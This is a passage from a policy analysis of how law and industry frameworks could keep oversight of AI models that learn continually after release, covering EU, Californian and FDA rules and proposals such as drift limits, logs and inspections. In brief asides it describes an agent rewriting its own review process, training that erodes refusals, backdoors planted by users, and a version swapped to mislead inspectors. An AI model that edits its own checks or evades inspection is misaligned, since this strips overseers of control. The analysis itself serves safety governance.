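The total includes computing done before the final training step. If a company generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, it should count the computing used to generate all 100. A company using SEAL would seem to have to count the computing used to generate all five self-edits for each passage, including the four it rejected. The guidelines do not make clear whether Cursor would have to count the computing it uses to answer customers when it later trains on those answers.

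Computing used purely for evaluation is exempt. The mathematics sessions run by Fan and colleagues consisted mostly of tests, but these may not qualify because they also helped to improve the model. If the tests were exempt, even the most successful edit would add almost nothing to the computing total.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. A model could therefore start below the threshold and come under the law after enough updates.

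California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must publish the report before deployment. The state does not have to approve the report or the model.

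The computing threshold determines which models the law covers but not which modifications are substantial, so a developer has room to judge an update by its effects. To catch gradual change, the developer could compare each checkpoint with the version described in its last published report.

Some of SB 53's duties apply to the company as a whole. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) also mentions regular reporting to the state. These duties could continue however many times a model is updated. But catastrophic risk means harm such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, so the law probably would not address a model gradually becoming more flattering.

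The Future of Privacy Forum compared SB 53 with the 2025 bill that became New York's RAISE Act, which also deals with severe harm from advanced models. It describes the bill's liability standard as narrower because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording could matter a great deal for a model that learns from its users, since a developer could argue that the users' behaviour made the harm probable. The comparison predates New York's final law and does not cover how the state counts later training.

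### One model, five updates a day

To compare the rules, suppose a model took exactly 10^25 operations to train and then receives five updates a day, each using 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the original training. A third of the original training is about 3.33 × 10^24 operations, or 333.3 updates, so the updates together pass one third with the 334th, which is the fourth update on day 67.

| Rule | Threshold | When the total passes it | Are successive updates added together? | Whose updates? |
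|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption for systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations in all | First update | Yes | The provider's |
| EU one-third test | More than a third of the original training | Update 334, on day 67 | The guidelines are silent | Only those of another company that modifies the model |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in all | Update 9,001, on day 1,801 | Yes | Orrick's summary draws no distinction |

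The first row is approximate because the Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. For this model, 30 percent is about 300 updates, or 60 days of learning. A recital to the Act also refers to computing used "prior to deployment", although the Commission asks providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life.

In the second row, whether the company becomes a provider depends on what counts as one modification. The guidelines refer to the computing used for "the modification" and have no rule for adding up a series. If each update is a separate modification, it uses only 0.1 percent of the original computing, and the company could continue for decades without reaching a third. If the updates are added together, the company becomes a provider on day 67.

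Adding the updates together fits the purpose of the test better, because the 334th version contains the effects of all the earlier updates. Counting each update separately would let a company avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into small pieces. But a cumulative count would require the company to record every update, and regulators would have to decide whether a long break or a change of method starts a new count.

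The original provider's duties already cover the model's whole lifecycle, so the one-third test only determines when a second company should have duties too. The same updates therefore never create a new model if the original provider makes them. California's approach appears simpler. If its total includes all later training, regardless of who did it, a company that fine-tuned another developer's frontier model would start with a total above 10^26.

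SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a model it already covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives that threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Updates of the size in this example would have reached 3 × 10^25 operations on day 600, if they counted as one course of fine-tuning.

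The same article warns that computing is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. In the example, the model doesn't change in any special way on day 67. The guidelines allow for this to some extent, because the underlying question is whether the modification caused a significant change. But computing is easier to measure, and the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the deciding test.

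### Can the law follow control to the user?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use would weaken rules about models and rules about the companies that make them. On rules about models, he argues that if a model can gain abilities in use, the computing used before release becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do, and an audit done before release may no longer apply. If every user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users.

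Some lawmakers and scholars prefer to regulate the conduct of developers as organisations. Wilf-Townsend thinks this would become less effective too, because important changes could happen after the model leaves the developer. Today the leading laboratories control their models and know the most about them. With continual learning, some of that control would pass to users who cannot test a model properly and may not realise it has changed.

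In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. As an insurance agent uses the product, the model learns to discriminate illegally against clients, which the agent never intended. The agent's behaviour caused the change, but the developer and the software company were better able to understand the danger.

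The EU's high-risk rules would not give a clear answer. If they covered this product, and the software company had planned for it to learn while keeping the treatment of different groups within set limits, learning to discriminate beyond those limits would probably be a substantial modification. According to Schnurr, a third party that makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system. That rule works well if a business deliberately retrains a product, but the agent only used it.

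If ordinary use counted as making the modification, the agent would have to carry out a conformity assessment with little idea how. It seems more sensible for the software company to remain responsible, since it designed the way the product learns. But the definition of substantial modification doesn't require this, and the planned guidelines would be a good place to settle the question.

Under the rules for general-purpose models, the agent would not become a provider, because one person's use would involve far less than a third of the original training compute. But the same threshold means that nobody would have to assess the agent's version as a separate model. The original developer's continuing duties might cover the change if it still hosted the weights, but if the agent's copy ran on an office computer, the developer might not know that it had changed.

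None of this determines who would have to compensate the clients. The Commission's guidelines don't cover other EU laws, including those on liability. A court would have to apply those laws to a fault that developed gradually through the actions of at least three parties.

Wilf-Townsend's argument is strongest for copies that users control. It is weakest for a service like Composer, because Cursor controls every update and rules about the company could still work well. The EU and California already count at least some later training, which partly answers his concern about thresholds fixed at release. Counting later training helps with one central model that grows over time, but not with a million personal copies that each use very little computing.

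He considers his predictions speculative, and accepts that continual learning may prove harmless or never arrive. If it becomes a problem, he expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspections of individual copies, or rules on how developers let their models change. Monitoring each person's copy could seriously invade privacy, because what the copy learned would often come from that person's conversations. The exception in Article 43 is an early version of a rule on how models may change, and an inspector could check the limits a provider has set without reading every conversation.

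## US medical device rules that approve a model's future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan, a document that describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes later without asking again. The EU has a similar exception for changes fixed in advance, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the FDA's plans the most developed outside reference point for it.

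### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that can improve with new data. A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which introduced the idea of change plans, lists a significant effect on clinical performance among the reasons a software change could require a new submission. Retraining that made a device much more accurate could therefore require one, just like a change that made it riskier.

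A locked algorithm is like a frozen model, while an adaptive one keeps learning from new data. Some devices fall between the two, because a manufacturer can lock a device, retrain it a year later and lock the new version. The FDA now places devices on a range, from those that change once a year or less to those that change continuously. It separately considers whether software or a person implements each change.

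### What the FDA approves

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new application. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require notice if the device stops working as intended.

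The FDA explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's 2025 reissue is the current version and asks for the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, also mention a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as in the earlier version. The guidance is not binding, although the statute is. The three parts are:

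1. a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve
2. a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and the way users will receive it
3. an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others

In slides, the FDA describes the first part of a plan for future changes as "what" the algorithm is meant to become and the second as "how" it will change. The agency must be satisfied with the device and every planned change before it authorises a plan. If it isn't satisfied with a planned change, it may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. It recommends that manufacturers propose only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

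### An update to lung-scan software

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe an update to Fibresolve under its change plan.

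Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The software combines the results of the two models. If the forced vital capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. None of the patients were in the training data. Surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in 94.7 percent of all cases, so the researchers could check the software against unusually reliable diagnoses. The protocol set minimum levels for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

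| | Required level | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 found three more cases than version 1 and raised three fewer false alarms. These gains are too small to show that version 2 is better, but it only had to exceed the required levels and be no more than ten points worse than version 1. Because the 300 patients were only a sample, the whole range of plausible differences had to lie above −10. The low ends of the two ranges were −1.2 and −0.5, so version 2 passed easily.

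Ten points is a generous allowance. Version 2 would still have passed this comparison if it had scored three points below version 1 on sensitivity with the same uncertainty, because the low end of the uncertainty range would have been about −8. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, four such updates could each pass and still leave the device 12 points below the original.

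The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Cursor's tests, by contrast, compare a new checkpoint with the previous one. The statute contains a similar safeguard. Manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made later under the existing device's plan.

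In the protocol, the manufacturer should commit to recording the failure and not making the change if a new version fails its tests. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If Fibresolve's new version had failed, version 1 would have stayed in use. A manufacturer that released a failed version would generally be breaking the law, and the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

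A weakness of the Fibresolve test is that IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients in the study that supported version 1's authorisation, and their records come from collections made between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them allows a fair comparison but provides little evidence about how the model performs on today's patients and scanners. If the company kept reusing them, its developers could gradually learn what suits this group, a problem that Yang and colleagues avoided by testing each update on fresh questions. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep their data up to date and prevent bias from repeated use of a test set.

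### Changes that need a new submission

Planned changes must keep a device within its intended use. The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A new claim that it can predict instability before it begins |
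| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of air around a collapsed lung |

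The ventilator example shows that a plan sets the method as well as the aim. The manufacturer makes the change it described but uses a different standard to decide which answers are correct, so the FDA's approval no longer covers the change. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't simply loosen a test that its new version has failed.

### Automatic and local changes

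The guidance covers devices that update themselves, a process it also calls continuous learning. The FDA says it will consider plans for these devices, but warns that they are more complex and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first. It suggests limiting the range of automatic updates with "boundaries or guardrails". For example, a plan might let an alarm adjust its threshold only between two tested values.

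A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals. It should specify which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software to work better at particular sites and installs the new version only there. This addresses the problem of diverging copies, but each local version must still pass the tests in the protocol, which is manageable for 20 hospitals but much harder for a million personal assistants.

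In all six of the FDA's worked examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change, and no device updates itself. Under a plan, the FDA doesn't review each update, but people may still be involved because manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes under their own quality systems.

### How many devices use the plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43, or 5.4 percent, had a change plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. If both counts were right and covered the same kinds of device, only 15 of the 626 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 would have had plans, so the researchers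 probably selected devices or identified plans differently.

Continuous learning is rarer still. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and describes those on the market as generally locked, meaning that they do not change with use. Fibresolve's version 2 did not learn from use either, since IMVARIA trained it on the same group of patients as version 1. The plans therefore show that the FDA can approve occasional updates in advance, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do the same for a model that changes continuously.

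### Criticism of the plans

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, so they conclude that other, unidentified barriers must exist. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* adds that there is little public evidence on whether the plans save as much time as manufacturers hoped. Some manufacturers may also not expect to make changes large enough to need a plan.

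The public record of the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in each plan (a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users) and found all four for only 72 percent of plans. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and the tests, but it lets companies leave out trade secrets. The agency can still check the full plan, but a hospital may not know exactly what the manufacturer has permission to change.

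*AEGIS* raises a more serious criticism. It argues that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a slow loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. A device can get worse this way even when its weights are fixed, for example because a hospital buys new scanners. The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance, where it expects manufacturers to monitor performance as they make changes and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. But this helps only with the few devices that have a plan.

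### What general-purpose models lack

With a change plan, the FDA decides on a range of changes in advance, and the manufacturer decides whether each later version falls within that range. This works for Fibresolve because the software has a narrow purpose, researchers can compare its answers with a diagnosis, and IMVARIA could say beforehand what it wanted to change.

People use the same general-purpose model to write programs, ask about symptoms and plan holidays. No set of 300 test cases can represent all of those uses, and a limit based on intended use would exclude very little.

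Some of these tasks have measurable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, but there is often no agreed correct answer when someone asks for advice about a marriage. User ratings are a poor substitute. OpenAI found that such ratings had helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

The range of change is also hard to foresee. Guo and colleagues' Llama model, for example, became much less safe while it learned unrelated subjects. The FDA's patient monitor also gains an ability that nobody planned, and its manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to claim that ability as a use of the device. Users of a general model may discover an ability that the developer never advertised, so a rule that depends on the developer's claims would not cover it.

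The developer of any model could still use several parts of the method by writing down the tests before training, comparing each version with the original and keeping the old version in service if the new one fails. The difficulty is choosing tests that cover enough of what the model does. A plan that guaranteed only a chatbot's accuracy in mathematics would not protect against a change in how it treats distressed users.

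A medical product built on a general model falls between these cases. The FDA can define the purpose of software that drafts radiology reports, but the company that supplies the underlying model may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine, which would change the device without any action by its manufacturer.

The FDA raised this kind of problem in a discussion paper on generative AI, released on 18 August 2026. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) said devices that use generative AI may bring risks that earlier medical AI did not. The law firm Katten notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. One proposal in the paper would let the supplier of a general model file information about it with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device manufacturer would still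 have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

The paper asks 26 questions and sets no rules. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) notes that the paper's ideas for monitoring devices after sale may require new legal powers. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington (2026), another law firm, expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the agency authorised the first change plans before finishing its guidance on them.

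## Proposals for limits that survive continuous change

Advance approval suits a medical device that changes once a year, but a model updated every five hours, the fastest pace at which Cursor updates Composer, goes through 144 versions in 30 days. Researchers, lawyers and companies have suggested several ways to keep some human control over such a system. Some proposals repeat the release decision more often, and others replace it with a different kind of check.

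### A human decision on every promotion

The most direct proposal is to repeat the release decision for every new version. A company may train as much as it likes, but a person must approve each version before it serves anyone. On a strict reading, the Beijing statement could require this. Fan and colleagues recommend it in their mathematics paper for models that edit their own weights, and Irregular wants a similar check when a coding agent retrains a model.

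Five-hour intervals would require about 34 approvals a week. If a serious review took one person two full days, the company would need about 14 reviewers, and the model in training would be nine or ten versions ahead by the time each review was finished. With less time, a reviewer would mostly confirm test scores.

The company could instead deploy only occasional, tested snapshots of the model, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts. Each snapshot would be an ordinary frozen model, so the existing rules would work.

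The drawbacks of this option grow as models learn more from use. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from their users, the company would lose four months of learning during that gap, and a rival with a weaker model could use the time to catch up. A company that waited for careful approval while others did not would have a strong reason to hurry its reviewers.

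OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for an earlier decision point, at which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement could also apply to a run that never ends, because developers would need the documentation before each new stretch of training. But a rule would have to specify how long a stretch can be, whether in days, updates or computing power.

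### Approving the update rule

A regulator could approve the way a system learns instead of each individual update. The EU's exception for planned changes and the FDA's change plans already do this for products with a narrow purpose. According to Wilf-Townsend, its feasibility for general models depends on whether regulators can permit some kinds of learning and block others.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe features that would make an update rule easier to approve:

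- **Contractive updates** bring slightly different copies of a system closer together, so small differences fade.
- **Gated adaptation** stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts of its behaviour are reliable.
- **Circuit breakers** pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict where the system is going.

An example with one number shows why the first would help. Let d be the gap, in percentage points, between a system's refusal rate and that of the tested version. Suppose each update shrinks the existing gap by 5 percent, while new experience adds at most 0.1 points:

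d_{t+1} ≤ 0.95d_t + 0.1

If the gap starts at zero, it can never exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2 points, however many updates there are. If nothing shrank the gap, it could keep growing. But the pull towards the tested version could also erase useful lessons. Pacchiardi and colleagues present contraction as a direction for research and acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore all of these ideas.

An approved rule can still produce bad results if the data are bad. Cursor's engineers did not foresee that the reward function they wrote for Composer would encourage broken tool calls. Users may also attack the process. Patel asks how a company that combines lessons from all its users would stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, in the shared model.

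The approval also lapses if the rule changes. The agent Hope rewrote part of its own review process, so anyone who had approved the old process would have had to review the new one. People would therefore need to control changes to the rule itself, which are much rarer than updates in a system like Composer.

### Bounds on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests that a deployed model should have to stay within a measurable distance of its reference checkpoint, the version evaluators tested, and should be re-evaluated automatically if it goes further. The LessWrong post makes a related distinction between bounded updates and unbounded ones, which let an agent move arbitrarily far from its tested checkpoint. The post expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the public.

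The effect of a limit on change depends heavily on which version each update is compared with. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests at release. The company's rule allows each five-hour update to lower this rate by up to 0.1 percentage points compared with the previous version, and every update lowers it by the full amount.

| Update | Time since release | Refusal rate | Loss against previous version | Loss against reference |
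|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 94.9% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 4 days, 4 hours | 93.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 72 | 15 days | 87.8% | 0.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 144 | 30 days | 80.6% | 0.1 points | 14.4 points |

All 144 updates pass, but by the end of the month the model answers almost four times as many harmful requests as it did at release. A limit of 2 points below a fixed reference would take effect at update 20.

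This is the worst case, because every change goes in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.1 points, the rate would typically move by 0.1 × √144 = 1.2 points after 144 updates, and the model would usually stay within the limit. But Shao and colleagues saw a gradual decline in models that trained on their own tasks, so a developer can't assume that the changes will cancel out.

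The fixed reference also makes testing much cheaper. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of size δ in a rate near p, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

trials on each version. With p = 0.95, a change of 0.1 points (δ = 0.001) takes about 760,000 trials, while a change of 2 points (δ = 0.02) takes about 1,900. Over the month, comparing each version properly with its predecessor would take about 109 million trials. Comparing each with the reference would take about 274,000.

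Even so, a test with 1,900 trials would miss one in five 2-point losses on the first attempt, although testing the next version would give another chance to catch them. If nothing had changed all month, the test would also falsely flag three or four of the 144 versions as significantly worse than the reference.

An average refusal rate can also hide a serious loss. If 5 percent of test requests concern biological weapons, the refusal rate for those requests could fall by 40 percentage points while the overall rate fell by only 2. Separate limits for 20 kinds of request would avoid this, but testing them would take about 38,000 trials for each version.

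When the model reaches the limit, the company can restore the reference and lose 20 updates' worth of learning, or it can test the current version fully and make that the new reference. If it always chose the new reference without asking whether the loss was acceptable, the model could end up about 14 points lower after seven new references in a month. Someone therefore has to decide each time whether the reference may move. People would then make about seven decisions a month, which is far more realistic than 144.

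The bound has to apply to behaviour, because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, one small step was enough to remove most refusals from the fragile models. Because the bound applies to behaviour, it protects only the behaviour that someone thought to test. According to the Oxford essay, the theory needed for such bounds is not yet mature.

### Logs of what the system learned

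The same essay proposes detailed logs of what a model learns in use, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. For an agent that writes notes, the log could be the notes and every edit to them. For a model that changes its weights, the log could record the data used for each update, the reward function, the test results, and a hash of the weights before and after.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a broader plan for the company's own research, under the heading "eyes on everything". Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development activities and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude.

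Logs are most useful together with saved checkpoints. If a fault appeared suddenly and stayed, an investigator could find the first faulty version among a month's 144 in at most eight tests, by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so the month's versions would need about 288 terabytes, which a large company could easily store. The search works less well for a gradual decline, because the change is spread across many versions.

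It can also be hard to tell from a log why a behaviour changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that became more likely to talk about goblins after its training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Someone reading the record of that reward would have had no reason to expect this. Weakened refusals could be just as hard to trace when every training example is harmless. A full log would also contain a lot of users' code and conversations, which the company would have to keep for as long as an investigation might need them.

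### Separating fixed parts from changing parts

The essay also suggests dividing a system into stable components that hold its safety behaviour and plastic ones that learn. A developer could, for example, freeze the original weights and store everything new in an adapter or a file of notes. If the system went wrong, the developer could remove the new part and return to the tested model.

A model's behaviour can still change when one part of it is frozen. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and the frozen part contributes +2 for a request to write malware. If the adapter learns to contribute −3 whenever the user mentions penetration testing, the total is −1 and the model answers, even though the safety component is intact. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested had frozen weights throughout, and its refusals of harmful coding requests still fell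 by almost half.

A developer could put the fixed part outside the learner, as a filter that reads each answer and blocks harmful ones. But a filter tuned to the released version can miss new kinds of failure, and it may also block things the system has since learned to handle correctly.

Limits on the changing part may also make a model less capable. The LessWrong post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require continual changes to the weights, if language models could do it at all. If he is right, the pressure to remove the limits will be greatest in the most ambitious research.

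### Monitoring internal mechanisms

The Oxford essay compares current evaluations to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. An inspector could check whether the brakes are still connected instead of repeating the test. For a model, this would mean using interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still intact after each update.

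Suppose researchers knew that 50 internal features produce a model's refusals. A program could check those 50 after every batch of updates, which would be quicker than testing the model on thousands of requests. The check might also give an earlier warning, since a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model started to fail behavioural tests.

However, researchers developed these methods for models that don't change. An update could move a feature or spread its function across many others, and the check would raise a false alarm. It could also leave all 50 features working but create a route around them, and the check would pass a model that no longer refuses. The essay calls for methods that can follow a mechanism through millions of updates, and acknowledges that these don't exist yet. Even good ones would miss a fault in an agent's tools, since that code is outside the model.

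### Inspection by calendar

The remaining proposal is to check the system on a schedule, regardless of when it changes. In August 2026, Patel argued that if companies update their base models every day from millions of work sessions, the period between the end of training and the start of deployment will stop being a meaningful category. He concluded that a government that wants safety evaluations should inspect the companies monthly or quarterly. He also thinks it would be a mistake to fix a regulatory system now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in ten, and a law could entrench an outdated approach.

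Calendar-based inspections don't require a definition of training, release or a new model, because the inspector tests whatever is in service, including its notes, adapters and tools. However, a model can cross a limit between visits and go undetected until the next one. In the hypothetical example, a monthly inspection would find the 14.4-point loss almost 26 days after the model crossed the 2-point limit. A company could also restore an older version for the visit, unless the inspector checked the hashes or arrived unannounced.

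Anthropic's experience suggests that a short interval has drawbacks too. Its 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round finished three days late because staff wanted to improve the tests. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, after finding that the faster schedule made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. A monthly inspection of that depth would be even harder. But a refusal test with 1,900 trials could run every day without much effort, so different tests could follow different schedules.

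Patel's two arguments are somewhat at odds. If the problem with current proposals is that they depend on a stage that may disappear, a law requiring regular inspections would avoid that problem and could pass now. He also predicts that learning from users will push companies to release their best models sooner, which makes voluntary restraint less dependable. His case against writing the details into law is stronger, since Anthropic has published nine versions of its own policy in under three years. A legislature could require companies to allow inspections and let a regulator choose the tests and how often inspections happen.

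Scheduled inspections fit well with rules aimed at companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large AI developers as organisations, rather than their models or how those models are used. American law already takes this approach in insurance and financial services, where risky products also change quickly. Regulating developers would work less well, as Wilf-Townsend warns, if the important changes happened after the models reached customers.

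Inspectors could also stay on site. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment from a secure area inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. On-site staff can notice a change between scheduled reports. But OpenAI runs the programme voluntarily, whereas a government inspector would have a legal right to enter.

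### What makes companies reassess a model

The leading companies' frameworks use a mixture of triggers. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, relies mainly on elapsed time. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every release. Each report covers all publicly deployed models as of a chosen date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

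Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It also does so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. An earlier version of its policy also required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both computing power and gains in efficiency.

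Under this policy, a Risk Report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so on a five-hour cycle it could be 144 versions out of date when published. The capability trigger would work better, because it compares a new model with those already analysed rather than with its immediate predecessor, so many small gains would eventually count. However, a public model that stopped refusing harmful requests without becoming more capable might not trigger anything until the next report.

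OpenAI relies more on capability thresholds. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical threshold for those that could create new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI assigned that level after further evaluations, so new evidence, as well as a new version, can lead to a new decision.

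Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the summer and that its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still organises safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. A model that learned from the public would be in the research and release stages at once, and would presumably need the safeguards for both.

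On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a further plan, under which all leading developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before continuing development. OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A learning system could cross such a threshold on any day, even without a release. But perplexity is a poor measure of refusals, which can weaken while general ability hardly changes, as Guo and colleagues found with Llama.

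Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in a similar direction. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a safety review before the public launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also calls for one before large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

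| Framework | What triggers a new assessment | Effect on a model updated every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significant gain in capability or internal risk | Regular reports, plus an extra analysis once small gains add up |
| OpenAI, capability thresholds | High or Critical capability | A new decision when some version reaches a threshold |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Depends on how long each stretch of training lasts |
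| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold compute, or three months of fine-tuning | At least every three months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A launch at a critical capability level | Depends on whether each update counts as a launch |

### A separate copy for each customer

All these methods become harder to apply when every customer has a different model. With 100 customers and an update every five hours, there would be 14,400 versions a month, and testing them all against the reference would take about 27 million trials.

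The cost of running separate copies may limit how many exist. A computer runs a large model efficiently only when it answers many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to make full use of the hardware. Running a private set of weights for one person could be less efficient by a factor of 100 or more. Full copies would therefore make sense mainly for large organisations, while individuals would get adapters or notes.

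An inspector could test a random sample of the copies. If 1 percent of them had become harmful, a sample of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one harmful copy, and a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance. Sampling works much less well for a fault that affects one copy in 10,000. A company that hosts all the copies could run the same automatic test on each and send the inspector those that had drifted furthest. This would involve reading far fewer customer conversations than monitoring every copy continuously.

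### Models that nobody else can inspect

None of these proposals works well against someone who downloads an open model and lets it learn on a private computer. The LessWrong post predicts that open-source agents with unbounded updates will appear once continual learning is widespread. If they were much more capable than bounded ones, companies would be under pressure to offer unbounded agents too.

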